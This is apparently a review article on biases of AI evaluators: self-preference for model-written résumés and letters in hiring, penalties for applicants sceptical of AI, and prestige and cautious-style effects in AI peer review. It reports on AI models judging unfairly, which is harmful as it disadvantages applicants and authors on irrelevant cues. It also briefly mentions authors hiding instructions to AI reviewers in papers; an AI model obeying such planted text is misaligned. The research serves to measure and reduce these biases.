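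The controls account for differences in style better than differences in content. A model that has read the whole résumé can mention facts that the applicant left out of the summary. In one example, the applicant wrote about customer service and analytical skills, while GPT-4-turbo's version added a degree, a second language and experience in education and healthcare. An evaluating model that saw only the two summaries could reasonably have treated these as extra qualifications.

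To deal with this problem, a second experiment had the models polish the applicant's own summary and instructed them not to add or remove information. The table gives the bias after controls in both experiments, calculated from the study's coefficients. The share of choices for the model's own text is in brackets.

| Model | New summary | Polished summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% (91%) | 49% (74%) |
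| Llama 3.3 70B | 79% (89%) | 69% (84%) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78% (89%) | 47% (73%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% (86%) | 64% (82%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% (84%) | 54% (77%) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67% (83%) | 63% (82%) |
| Mistral-7B | 28% (64%) | 26% (63%) |

The bias fell in every model but remained large in most. The two smallest models, with one and three billion parameters, had little or no bias in either experiment.

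Xu and colleagues also paid 18 people to judge summaries without knowing who had written them. Each person judged 30 pairs, and three people judged each pair. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B tended to choose their own summaries even when the raters preferred the applicant's. This is the study's best evidence that the models were not simply choosing better writing, although each pair had only three raters, none of whom were recruiters.

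### The simulated shortlist and two remedies

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues asked three of the models to choose a shortlist of four from pools of ten summaries. Each pool contained two summaries for each of five people, one written by the applicant and one by the evaluating model. There were 30 pools for each of 24 occupations. Xu and colleagues report that a candidate with a model-written summary was 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

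If "60% more likely" is a ratio, the model-written summaries filled about 2.5 of the four places. But the study uses the same phrase elsewhere for a difference between two selection rates, and a difference of 60 percentage points would mean 3.5 places. Either way, the simulation again left out the rest of each résumé.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, they instructed the evaluating model to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text and focus on its quality. In the second, they took a majority vote among the evaluating model and the two smallest models.

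| Bias towards own text | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority vote | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The vote reduced the bias more, but much of that reduction may have come from adding noise. If the two small models chose at random, the large model's choice would win three quarters of the votes, because only one of them would need to agree with it, and the bias would fall by half, from 82% to 41% for GPT-4o. If the small models shared a tendency, such as picking whichever summary came first, they would outvote the large one even more often. Xu and colleagues measured how often the panel chose model-written text, but not whether it chose the better summary. An employer using this method might get a less biased screener that is also worse at recognising good applicants.

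### When every applicant uses a model

The comparison with human text cannot show whether a model favours its own writing or any model's writing. Xu and colleagues had models choose between their own summaries and another model's, with mixed results. After controls, DeepSeek-V3 had a bias towards its own text of 15.5% when the alternative was Llama 3.3 70B's and 12% when it was GPT-4o's. GPT-4o had shown the strongest bias against human text, but it had no significant preference for its own text over Llama's and significantly preferred DeepSeek's to its own.

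Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested this situation on a larger scale and with newer models. They chose ten real job advertisements and 50 real CVs for each, half a close match for the job and half a moderate one. Eleven models each wrote a cover letter for every candidate. Nine of these models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then scored the candidates one at a time from 1 to 10, based on the CV alone, the letter alone or both. Each model scored every application four times in each format, for a total of 414,000 evaluations.

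Pagan and colleagues measured the preference for a writer by comparing a candidate's score with that writer's letter to the same candidate's average score over all eleven letters. When the evaluating models saw only the letter, candidates with letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above their average, and those with letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 0.53 points below it. When the models also saw the CV, the largest average gain was 0.12 points. By comparison, when the models saw only the CV, closely matched candidates scored 2.25 points higher than moderately matched ones.

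Including the CV also changed the ranking of writers. GPT-4o-mini's letters went from gaining 0.44 points to losing 0.05. Some models still favoured their own letters, with DeepSeek V4 Flash adding 0.22 points and GPT-5-mini 0.19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no self-preference.

Pagan and colleagues also tested how a shortlist would change depending on which model wrote the candidates' letters. They took each evaluating model's 25 best candidates by CV alone and counted how many fell out of the top 25 once the letters were added. About 8% dropped out even when the same model wrote everyone's letter. In the worst pairing, where all the stronger candidates used Llama-3.1-8B and all the weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2, a further 7.3% of the stronger candidates dropped out, or 1.8 of 25. For some evaluating models, this extra loss reached 3.2 of 25.

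In a real applicant pool, strong and weak candidates would both use a mix of writers, so the average loss should be smaller. But the two laptop models ranked last under every arrangement, which could harm applicants who cannot pay for a better one. Both are much smaller than the other models, so the disadvantage may come from their size rather than from running on a laptop.

An employer cannot easily avoid the problem by choosing a neutral evaluating model, because a model's neutrality can change with the documents it reads. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the least neutral of the nine models when it read only letters and the most neutral when it also read the CV. DeepSeek V3.2 became much less neutral with the CV. A test is therefore informative only if it uses the same documents as the employer's own process.

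### Why the two studies look so different

Xu and colleagues report a difference between two shares of choices, while Pagan and colleagues report points on a ten-point scale. Pagan and colleagues also calculated win rates from their scores, which allow a rough comparison. With the CV included, Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters beat other models' letters 56% of the time and lost 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. Xu and colleagues found gaps about as large between DeepSeek-V3's text and other models' text.

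The very large gaps appeared only between human and model text. Pagan and colleagues had no human-written letters in their study, but they suspect that applicants who use no AI face a bigger disadvantage than any it found.

A forced choice can also show a larger gap than separate scores, as it did in Rozado's tests of men's and women's CVs. A model comparing two summaries of the same person has little to judge except wording, unless it also has facts from a CV. The drop from 0.45 to 0.12 points when the CV was added supports this explanation, since the writers and evaluating models stayed the same. Neither study shows how a recent model would treat a human-written letter that comes with a full CV.

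### Their own text, or any model's?

Better evidence comes from outside hiring. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, had five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, write descriptions of 109 products, abstracts for 100 scientific papers and summaries of 250 films. The same models then chose between each model-written text and a human-written one for the same item, with every pair shown in both orders. Human research assistants also chose between the human-written texts and those by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, without knowing who had written them.

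| Text by GPT-4 | Chosen by models | Chosen by people |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | 89% | 36% |
| Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% |
| Film summaries | 70% | 58% |

People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so part of the models' preference may be for better writing. Laurito and colleagues therefore count as bias only the amount by which the models' preference exceeds people's. That amount is uncertain because only six people judged each type of text.

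Order effects can hide a preference for model-written text. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the model-written text in 90% of the remaining cases. Averaged over both orders, it would choose the model-written text only 58% of the time (half of 80%, plus 90% of 20%).

Because the same five models wrote and judged, the data can also show whether each one favoured itself. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, described the share of choices won by writer *i* with evaluating model *j* as

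*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *γ*[*i* = *j*].

Here *μ* is the overall average, *a* is how much all models favour a given writer's text, and *b* is how much an evaluating model favours model-written text in general. The last term, *γ*, applies only when a model judges its own text. For products, models chose model-written text 78.8% of the time when the writer was also the judge and 77.5% otherwise, so *γ* is 1.3 points.

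Across all three types of text, *γ* was 1.9 points. To test whether this could be due to chance, Żatuchin reassigned the evaluating models' names in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of these reassignments gave a result at least as large. The data were probably sufficient to detect a self-preference of five points, but not one of two or three. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the answer matters to the company's business. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

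Newer models have shown clearer self-preference in some tests. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers from November, found that all eight evaluating models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did. The estimated bias ranged from 0.32 to 2.94 and was largest in two GPT models. Claude Opus ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competing answers, but this was mostly justified because the other models also ranked Opus first.

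Results from other fields are mixed. Żatuchin cites a test by Yang and colleagues (2026) in which 20 models compared pairs of answers of equal quality. Eight favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other answer. Models may also favour text by other models in the same family. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), no model judged its own output, but models gave their own family an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points, according to Żatuchin. An applicant might therefore benefit from using any model from the company that developed the employer's model.

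### Possible explanations

Models may favour their own writing because they recognise it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models that were better at identifying their own summaries also favoured them more. Xu and colleagues based both their remedies on this idea, but the remedies do not test it, because an instruction to focus on quality could reduce the bias for other reasons.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models whether they had written each answer, then compared the marks the models gave. On a programming test, self-preference was much stronger for answers that a model recognised as its own, with a ratio of 1.88, where 1 would mean no bias. However, Żatuchin cites two studies in which models could not consistently recognise their own text. Recognition also may not cause the preference, since the same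 features of a text could lead a model both to recognise it and to prefer it.

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a model. If the model gives the *N* tokens of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*_N, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × … × *p*_N)^(−1/*N*). If every token has a probability of one half, for example, the perplexity is 2. A model's own text usually has low perplexity because the model tends to write tokens it gives a high probability. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found that models gave higher marks to low-perplexity text regardless of who wrote it. This could explain why models favour text by other models, since models trained on similar data should give each other's text low perplexity.

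Later tests suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. When the rubric study compared answers of similarly low perplexity, self-preference almost disappeared on health questions (a ratio of 1.03) but persisted on programming questions (1.48). *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference, and little sign that familiarity mattered, after controlling for quality and for how strictly each model marked.

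Pagan and colleagues measured 19 features of each cover letter and estimated how much each one raised the score. All nine evaluating models gave higher scores to letters that resembled the job advertisement, and the effect was almost three times as large as that of the next feature, readability. GPT-4o-mini's letters resembled the advertisements most, which helps explain why they did so well without the CV. After accounting for these features, knowing which model wrote a letter added almost nothing to predicting its score. These findings are correlational, and resemblance to the advertisement is partly a matter of substance, since a good letter should address the job. Żatuchin also cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference by a third to a half.

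Telling a model who wrote a text can also change how it judges the text. Pagan and colleagues report that Saraf and colleagues (2025) shifted models' preferences by up to 50% by adding a model's name, whether or not the name was correct. Claude and Gemini both favoured text labelled as Claude's. In the study of self- and other-labels, models gave their own output an average of 5.16 when the label was correct and 4.60 when it named another author. Labels cannot explain the hiring results, because the résumés and letters had none, but they could matter if applicants had to disclose which tool they used.

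**Better writing.** Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles and colleagues (2025) in which algorithmic help with résumés improved the writing and led to more hires. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of readers preferred abstracts edited by a model, while abstracts written entirely by a person and those written entirely by a model were each preferred by 27% to 28%. The preference for edited abstracts came mainly from readers who knew how each abstract had been written, so it may partly reflect their opinion of AI.

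A model may also prefer its own answer because it is correct. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates this from bias by looking only at questions the model got wrong. It compares how often the model prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts the difference as self-preference. According to Żatuchin, about half of the previously reported cases still counted as self-preference under this test.

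No single explanation fits all these results. Better writing cannot explain the product description results, because people liked the descriptions much less than models did, and self-recognition cannot explain why GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. A preference for features that many models share fits both results, and would also help explain why polishing résumés with AI changed so many of the small models' decisions in Chen and Xiao's test.

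### AI reviewers and AI-written papers

Laurito and colleagues used abstracts rather than full papers, and they asked models which paper to include in a literature review, not which to accept. *LLM-REVal* (2025) came closer to peer review by simulating a conference in which models wrote complete papers and other models reviewed them alongside matched papers by people. All three reviewing models gave the AI-written papers higher scores and accepted them more often.

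To check whether those AI-written papers were better, the researchers had two people judge each of the 15 pairs in which the AI-written paper had the largest lead. The human paper won 17 of the 30 judgements (56.7%) and the AI-written paper won 10 (33.3%), with three ties. With so few judgements, this split could easily occur by chance. The models had also probably overrated these AI-written papers more than most, because the researchers chose the pairs with the largest leads.

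*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and classed a text as AI-assisted if the share was above 15%. At ICLR, scores in AI-assisted reviews were higher than in other reviews by 0.25 points for papers that were not AI-assisted and by 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers. The 0.38-point difference looks like favouritism towards AI-assisted papers.

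Most of the difference disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers reviewed both with and without AI assistance, AI-assisted reviewers' extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers was only 0.10 points and not quite significant. AI-assisted reviewers were more lenient with weak papers of every kind, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak, making up 6.2% of the lowest-rated papers and 2.2% of the highest-rated. Sharma and colleagues found no significant favouritism among papers of similar quality, but each quality group had at most 173 AI-assisted papers, too few to rule out a modest effect.

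Reviews written entirely by GPT-4o showed a larger apparent bias. At ICLR 2025, they scored AI-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviews did, and other papers 1.62 points higher. But GPT-4o gave nearly every paper between 6 and 7, which can produce such a difference on its own. Human reviewers gave AI-assisted papers 4.15 on average and other papers 5.12. A reviewer who gave every paper 6.5 would be 2.35 points above the human average for the first group and 1.38 above it for the second, without preferring either. Among accepted papers, where quality varied less, GPT-4o showed no significant favouritism.

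The conference papers that Sharma and colleagues studied were mostly human work with some AI text, whereas models wrote the papers in *LLM-REVal* entirely. Models reviewing papers could therefore prefer fully AI-written ones without that preference appearing in the conference data.

### Applicants who trust AI

Models can also favour applicants for what they write about AI. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, had a model rewrite the introductions of 566 résumés in four ways. One version expressed trust in AI, one described practical use of it without taking a position, one stressed human checking of AI's work, and one did not mention AI. Seven models then compared pairs of versions of the same résumé, with each pair shown in both orders. In the table, each score is the percentage of comparisons the first version won minus the percentage it lost.

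| Model | Trusting against neutral | Neutral against sceptical | No mention against sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +15 | +46 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | +37 | +79 | +13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +6 | +62 | +54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −34 | +81 | +58 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +3 | +16 | +6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −2 | +72 | +62 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +16 | +72 | +21 |

All seven models penalised the résumé version that was sceptical of AI, although it was professional in tone and did not criticise AI harshly. Only some favoured the version that expressed trust in AI. Versions that mentioned AI favourably or neutrally usually beat those that did not mention it, even for jobs such as chef, where AI has little relevance. When Mao and colleagues compared different applicants instead of versions of one résumé, differences in qualifications limited the effect.

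Telling GPT-4o to ignore attitudes to AI unless they showed relevant competence reversed its preference for the trusting version over the neutral one, from +37 to −42. The instruction also raised the advantage of not mentioning AI over expressing scepticism from 13 to 82. A second remedy had the model score skills, impact and professionalism separately and record the attitude to AI in a field that did not count towards the score. This cut the trusting version's advantage over the one that did not mention AI from 81 to 14, but increased the sceptical version's disadvantage from 13 to 63. Mao and colleagues suggest that the model may have discarded real evidence of merit along with the attitude, since experience of checking an AI system's work can be a qualification for the job.

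## Do author names, institutions and writing style change a model's review of a paper?

Models often rate the same paper higher when it appears to come from a famous university, though a few experiments found no significant effect. They also often rate it lower when its claims sound cautious. The author's sex has had smaller and less consistent effects. Most of the models tested with named authors are now old.

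Whether a reviewer sees the author's name depends on the journal or conference. Most economics journals use single-blind review, in which reviewers know who wrote the paper. ICLR uses double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities.

### The same paper from different universities

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the full text of 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted and half rejected. Each prompt named one invented author at one university. They used eight highly ranked universities and eight lower-ranked ones, and paired each with a man's name and a woman's name, so every paper had 16 versions in each group. They compared each version in one group with each version in the other, for 256 comparisons per paper.

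The table shows the results for seven of the models on the rejected papers. The results for accepted papers were similar.

| Model | Higher-ranked university scored higher | Lower-ranked university scored higher | Same rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 26.9% | 7.6% | 65.4% |
| QwQ 32B | 21.9% | 9.7% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.6% | 6.9% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 15.3% | 10.4% | 74.3% |
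| Mistral Small | 14.3% | 4.4% | 81.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 5.8% | 1.8% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.0% | 0.9% | 95.1% |

The university usually made no difference to the rating. When it did, all nine models favoured the higher-ranked university more often.

Leaving out ties makes the effect look much larger. In an earlier version of *Justice in Judgment* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B favoured the higher-ranked universities in 90.5% of the papers that were not tied. The confidence interval and p-value for that figure are consistent with 19 papers out of 21, which suggests that the other 231 papers were tied.

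The researchers also looked for differences too small to change a whole-number rating. For the open models, they calculated an expected rating, Σ *r* × *P*(*r*), where *P*(*r*) is the probability the model gives to each rating *r* from 1 to 10. Suppose a model gives a paper a 6 with probability 0.7 and a 5 with probability 0.3. The most likely rating is 6, and the expected rating is 5.7. If the probabilities change to 0.6 and 0.4 when the paper lists a different university, the most likely rating is still 6, but the expected rating falls to 5.6.

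By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the higher-ranked university in 60.9% of comparisons of rejected papers and the lower-ranked one in 25.8%. Macharla Vasu and colleagues call this a hidden bias that training may have masked but not removed. But a difference of just 0.01 points counts as a win, so the 60.9% measures how often the model favoured the higher-ranked university, not by how much. The preference can still affect a review if the model draws its rating at random from these probabilities. In the invented example, a paper would receive a rating of 5 in 40 out of 100 reviews instead of 30.

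The author's record often mattered too. In one test, the author had either 100 publications at leading venues or none. Every model rated the paper higher with the long record in at least 20% of comparisons, and QwQ, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small did so in over 40%. Models rarely rated the paper higher when the author had no publications. A senior researcher also usually did better than an undergraduate. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini, favored the senior author in more than 25% of comparisons on accepted papers.

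The effect of the author's sex varied between models. On rejected papers from the University of Gondar in Ethiopia, Gemini rated the man higher in 19.0% of comparisons and the woman higher in 13.3%. Mistral Small rated the woman higher in 10.4% and the man higher in 5.3%. Both gaps were much smaller than the 19-point gap between universities in Gemini's ratings.

Some reviews gave the institution as a reason. One by Gemini said that the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints", and another review called an affiliation with Carnegie Mellon University "a good sign". Occasionally a model gave a lesser-known institution the benefit of the doubt instead. Machine learning papers usually have several authors, so the single name and university used here may have stood out more than they would in a normal submission.

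### Economics and general science

The effect also appears outside machine learning. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes (2025), in *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis*, collected one model's 27,090 evaluations of 9,030 economics submissions. The model distinguished better papers from worse ones, but it favoured prominent institutions, men and renowned economists.

A later version of *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis* used several models and varied the author's name on 30 papers from three journals of different quality. The names included leading economists of both sexes, lower-ranked economists and randomly generated names. According to The Unjournal's *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, the models favoured prominent men over prominent women, and elite, American and British universities over others. Real economists differ in fame as well as sex, so fame may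 explain some of the gap between prominent men and women.

In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing the authors. They took ten recent papers from the journal *PNAS*, in fields from microbiology to political science, and had GPT-4o-mini act as both editor and reviewer. The 40 invented names indicated different sexes and racial groups. Each name appeared with Harvard, Stanford or a much less prestigious public university in Massachusetts or California. The researchers asked the model five separate questions, 50 times each, about every combination of paper, name and university. Together with a set of anonymous controls, this produced 402,500 answers.

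Papers from the less prestigious universities received lower quality scores in all three broad areas of science. When the model acted as editor, this penalty remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. The effect of prestige on rejections was smaller and mostly did not remain significant after the correction. One exception was that women's disadvantage relative to men, in both the reviewer's quality scores and its rejections, was greater at the less prestigious universities.

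The 402,500 answers make the averages for these ten papers very precise, but ten papers from one journal cannot show how much the effect varies across science. *PNAS* had also accepted all ten, and the model recommended rejection only about 7% of the time on average, so prestige had little room to change the decision.

Adding an author's name and university can change a review, whatever their standing. In Howell and colleagues' audit, naming an author lowered the reviewer's rejection rate by 1.7 percentage points compared with the anonymous version. The earlier version of *Justice in Judgment* found that the direction of the change depends on the model. Compared with its decisions on anonymous papers, QwQ changed more rejections to acceptances than the reverse, whichever kind of university the author had. Two DeepSeek models changed more acceptances to rejections. Comparing two named institutions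 is therefore a fairer way to measure the effect of prestige than comparing a named institution with none.

### What a shift does near the cut-off

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI reviews science*, measured how an institution's prestige affects a paper's review score. They took 100 ICLR 2025 papers, 25 from each of the conference's four decision categories, and removed all information about the authors. Gemini 2.5 and GPT 5.1 then scored each paper from 0 to 10. The instructions included a sentence that described the paper as coming from a world-leading laboratory in some runs and from a lesser-known institution in others.

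| Model | World-leading laboratory | Lesser-known institution |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | +0.21 | −0.85 |
| GPT 5.1 | +0.29 | −0.59 |
| Average | +0.25 | −0.72 |

The penalty was almost three times the bonus. It affected 88% of papers, including some of the best.

Suppose a conference accepts every paper that scores at least 6, and each cue shifts all scores by its average amount.

| Score without a cue | With the high-prestige cue | With the low-prestige cue |
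|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 5.75, rejected | 4.78, rejected |
| 5.9 | 6.15, accepted | 5.18, rejected |
| 6.5 | 6.75, accepted | 5.78, rejected |
| 7.0 | 7.25, accepted | 6.28, accepted |

The prestige cue determines whether a paper is accepted if it would have scored between 5.75 and 6.72 without the cue. If scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 5.3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the conference would accept 32% of papers if none carried a cue, close to ICLR's real rate in 2025. It would accept 38% if all papers carried the high-prestige cue and 17% if all carried the low-prestige one.

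If half the papers carried each cue, a conference with a fixed number of places would have to lower its cut-off to about 5.8 to keep accepting 32% overall. It would then accept about 43% of the papers with the high-prestige cue and 21% of the others, although both groups were equally good.

In this example, the model's score alone decides the outcome. If it were averaged with the scores of three human reviewers who ignored prestige, the gap between the two cues would shrink from 0.97 points to 0.24. A sentence in the instructions is also a stronger signal than a university's name on the first page, because it can reasonably be read as a request to take the institution into account.

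### Small and null results

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found no significant effect from the prestige of a paper's affiliation. Five open models, including Llama 3.3 and Gemma 2, read 200 published papers on organ transplantation and guessed which quarter of the field's journal ranking each paper's journal fell in. Each paper had no affiliation, a prestigious one (the US National Institutes of Health) or a less prestigious one (the Walter Reed Army Institute). The p-values closest to significance were 0.054 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.08 for Gemma 2.

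The experiment may have missed a real effect. The most accurate model placed only 35% of papers in the right quarter, when guessing would have placed 25%. The models mostly chose the two middle quarters, so a slight preference might not have changed many answers. Walter Reed is also a well-known research institute, despite its low position in the ranking the researchers used. Their statistical test treated the three versions of each paper as unrelated. Comparing the versions of each paper with each other would have made small effects easier to detect.

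Shen and colleagues also describe an experiment by von Wedel and colleagues, who combined 30 abstracts with 30 affiliations and asked GPT-3.5 whether to accept each one. Higher-ranked affiliations raised the acceptance rate by only 1.7 percentage points. GPT-3.5 is an old model, however, and the experiment used no full papers.

*Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring* (Sajeva and Merialdo, 2026) reported mixed results for abstracts from computer science, mathematics, economics, physics and biology. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each abstract from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. In separate tests, the researchers added an invented CV that made the author look distinguished or undistinguished, or replaced the author with a famous researcher.

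The undistinguished CVs lowered scores more consistently than the distinguished CVs or famous names raised them. A distinguished CV had no significant effect on the scores given by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mixtral, and an undistinguished one had no significant effect on those given by Llama 3 8B. *When AI reviews science* found a similarly lopsided result. Here, part of the imbalance arose because many abstracts already had top marks without a CV, so a good CV could not raise them.

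To get round this, Sajeva and Merialdo looked for increases among the lowest-scoring abstracts and decreases among the highest-scoring ones. But if adding any text to the prompt changes scores unpredictably, the lowest scores will tend to rise and the highest to fall, whatever the CV contains. Testing a CV with no bearing on the author's standing would have shown how much of the change came from this effect.

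### Filenames and requests for help

The newest models still respond to a name, even when it appears only in a filename. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rated the writing quality of four short texts from 0 to 10. Popov wrote all four, including an exam answer and an overview of junior chess in Wales. Each text had six possible filenames: one neutral, two with a person's name (Sergey or Chen) and three with the name of an AI model. Each model rated every text 152 times under each filename.

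Changing the filename typically moved the average score by 0.1 to 0.2 points. On average, Claude and Gemini gave "Chen" about 0.05 points less than "Sergey", while GPT-6.1 Sol scored the two names almost the same. Differences on individual texts were larger but partly cancelled out in the averages. Gemini gave the exam answer 0.24 points more under "Chen" than under "Sergey", but gave a passage from a book 0.35 points less.

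Popov separated the part of a filename's effect that was the same for every text from the part that depended on the text. If the standard deviations of these parts are *s* and *t*, the consistent share of the variation is *s*²/(*s*² + *t*²). For Claude, *s* was 0.11 and *t* was 0.22, so about a fifth of the variation was consistent, compared with around 60% for the other two models. A second experiment with 90 AI-written texts gave similar shares.

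The filename's effect also depended on how the model received the file. In the main experiment, the filename was part of the prompt, and Claude rated the exam answer 0.69 points higher when it was labeled as Claude's in the filename. In a small further test, Popov had another Claude model pass on the requests. The same filename then made almost no difference when it was in the prompt, and it lowered the rating by 0.28 points when the text arrived as an uploaded file. Audits done by pasting text into a prompt may therefore give wrong results for systems that open files.

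These results neither confirm nor contradict the prestige effect, because none of the filenames indicated an author's standing. Popov also cites a 2026 study by Rospocher, who tested prestige more directly and found that authors' publication metrics and institutional rank affected models' scores.

Models don't favour high status in every academic decision. In *Need or Reputation*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of the people asking for it. When the choice was between people from two countries, with each pair shown in both orders, the three large models usually chose the person from the Global South, a group of mostly poorer countries. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 86.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 80.5% and GPT-4o 74.8%. Their preference mostly followed national income. The small models, Llama 3.1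 8B and Gemma 3n, usually chose the person from the Global North.

When choosing between academic ranks, most models preferred a PhD candidate to a tenured professor. GPT-4o did so in all but one of 1,568 decisions. This limits the prestige effect but doesn't contradict it, because the choice was about who needed help, while a reviewer judges whose work is better. A model could assume that a researcher in a poor country needs an article more and also that the same researcher's paper is probably weaker. The forced choice also mattered, since every model approved every request in a trial that presented them one at a time.

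### Confident and cautious prose

Writing style can influence a reviewer even when the paper is anonymous. In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 papers in four ways without changing the research. One version stated its claims confidently and another cautiously. The other two had features linguists associate with native and non-native writers of English, respectively, such as a wider or narrower vocabulary. The table shows how often each version received the higher rating.

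| Model | Confident | Cautious | Native | Non-native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 17% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 19% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 33% | 32% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 24% | 19% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 19% | 17% |
| GLM-4.7 | 55% | 19% | 37% | 34% |

All six models significantly preferred the confident version to the cautious one. None showed a significant preference between the native and non-native versions. To check that the test could detect such a preference, the researchers told three of the models to give substantial weight to style. All three then clearly favoured the native versions, GPT-5.5 by almost seven to one.

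The native and non-native versions also give a rough idea of how often decisions change without a consistent preference. With Claude, only one of the two versions met the acceptance threshold for 16.0% of papers, and it was the native version nearly as often as the non-native one. The figure was 23.8% for the confident and cautious versions, so many of those decisions would probably have changed even without a preference for confident wording. Claude accepted about 18 more papers in every 100 when the wording was confident rather than cautious, compared with five more for Gemini.

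Most of the effect seems to come from lower scores for cautious writing. All six models rated the cautious versions below the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 rated the confident versions above them. Adding hedges, such as "may" or "appears to", to the confident versions lowered the scores of all three models tested. Removing words that stress certainty had a smaller effect.

*When AI reviews science* found a similar result. Cautious rewriting lowered scores by 0.52 points with Gemini 2.5 and 0.26 with GPT 5.1. Bold rewriting also lowered scores slightly, by 0.10 and 0.24 points respectively.

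The cautious versions in *Style Over Substance?* contained 13.6 hedges per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. An author who adds only a few hedges might lose much less. The cautious versions also scored lowest on an automatic test of whether they stated the same facts as the originals, at 0.895 out of 1, compared with 0.965 for the confident versions. Much of that difference disappeared when the researchers removed the hedges, but some claims may have become weaker as well as more cautious.

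The confident tone made the models' reviews more favourable about the writing and also about the paper's methodology, theory and contribution, which had not changed.

Authors who hedge heavily, whether out of care, habit or their field's conventions, are likely to be at a disadvantage. They may include non-native writers, since linguists have found that non-native writers express certainty differently from native writers. But non-native English alone did not count against a paper here. When Claude compared a confident version in non-native English with a cautious version in native English, it preferred the confident one in 24% of papers and the cautious one in 4%. The non-native versions had no grammatical mistakes, so these results don't show how a model would treat a paper with faulty English.

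Authors can avoid the penalty by deleting caveats, but they would then understate the limits of their work. Some have gone further and hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers.

### Is prestige evidence of quality?

A defender of prestige could argue that famous universities produce better papers on average, so a reviewer who is unsure about a paper should take its origin into account. Statistically, this can be correct. If reading a paper gives an imperfect measure of its quality, the best estimate lies between that measure and the average for papers from similar institutions:

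estimate = *w* × (score from reading) + (1 − *w*) × (group average).

The weight *w* is near 1 when reading is reliable and near 0 when it isn't. If two groups of institutions differ by *D* points on average, the justified gap between two papers that read equally well, one from each group, is (1 − *w*) × *D*.

*When AI reviews science* found a gap of 0.97 points between the two cues. If a model's reading of the paper should count for 80% of the score, the groups would have to differ by 4.85 points on average to justify that gap, which is almost half the scale. If reading should count for only half, they would still have to differ by 1.94 points. A model that reads papers badly has more reason to rely on the institution, but its poor reading is also a reason not to use it as a reviewer.

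The model's associations with institutions may also be wrong. Howell and colleagues had a model write CVs for their invented authors and compared the CVs with national figures. The CVs exaggerated differences linked to prestige and reversed the real relationship between a university's prestige and its academics' chances of tenure.

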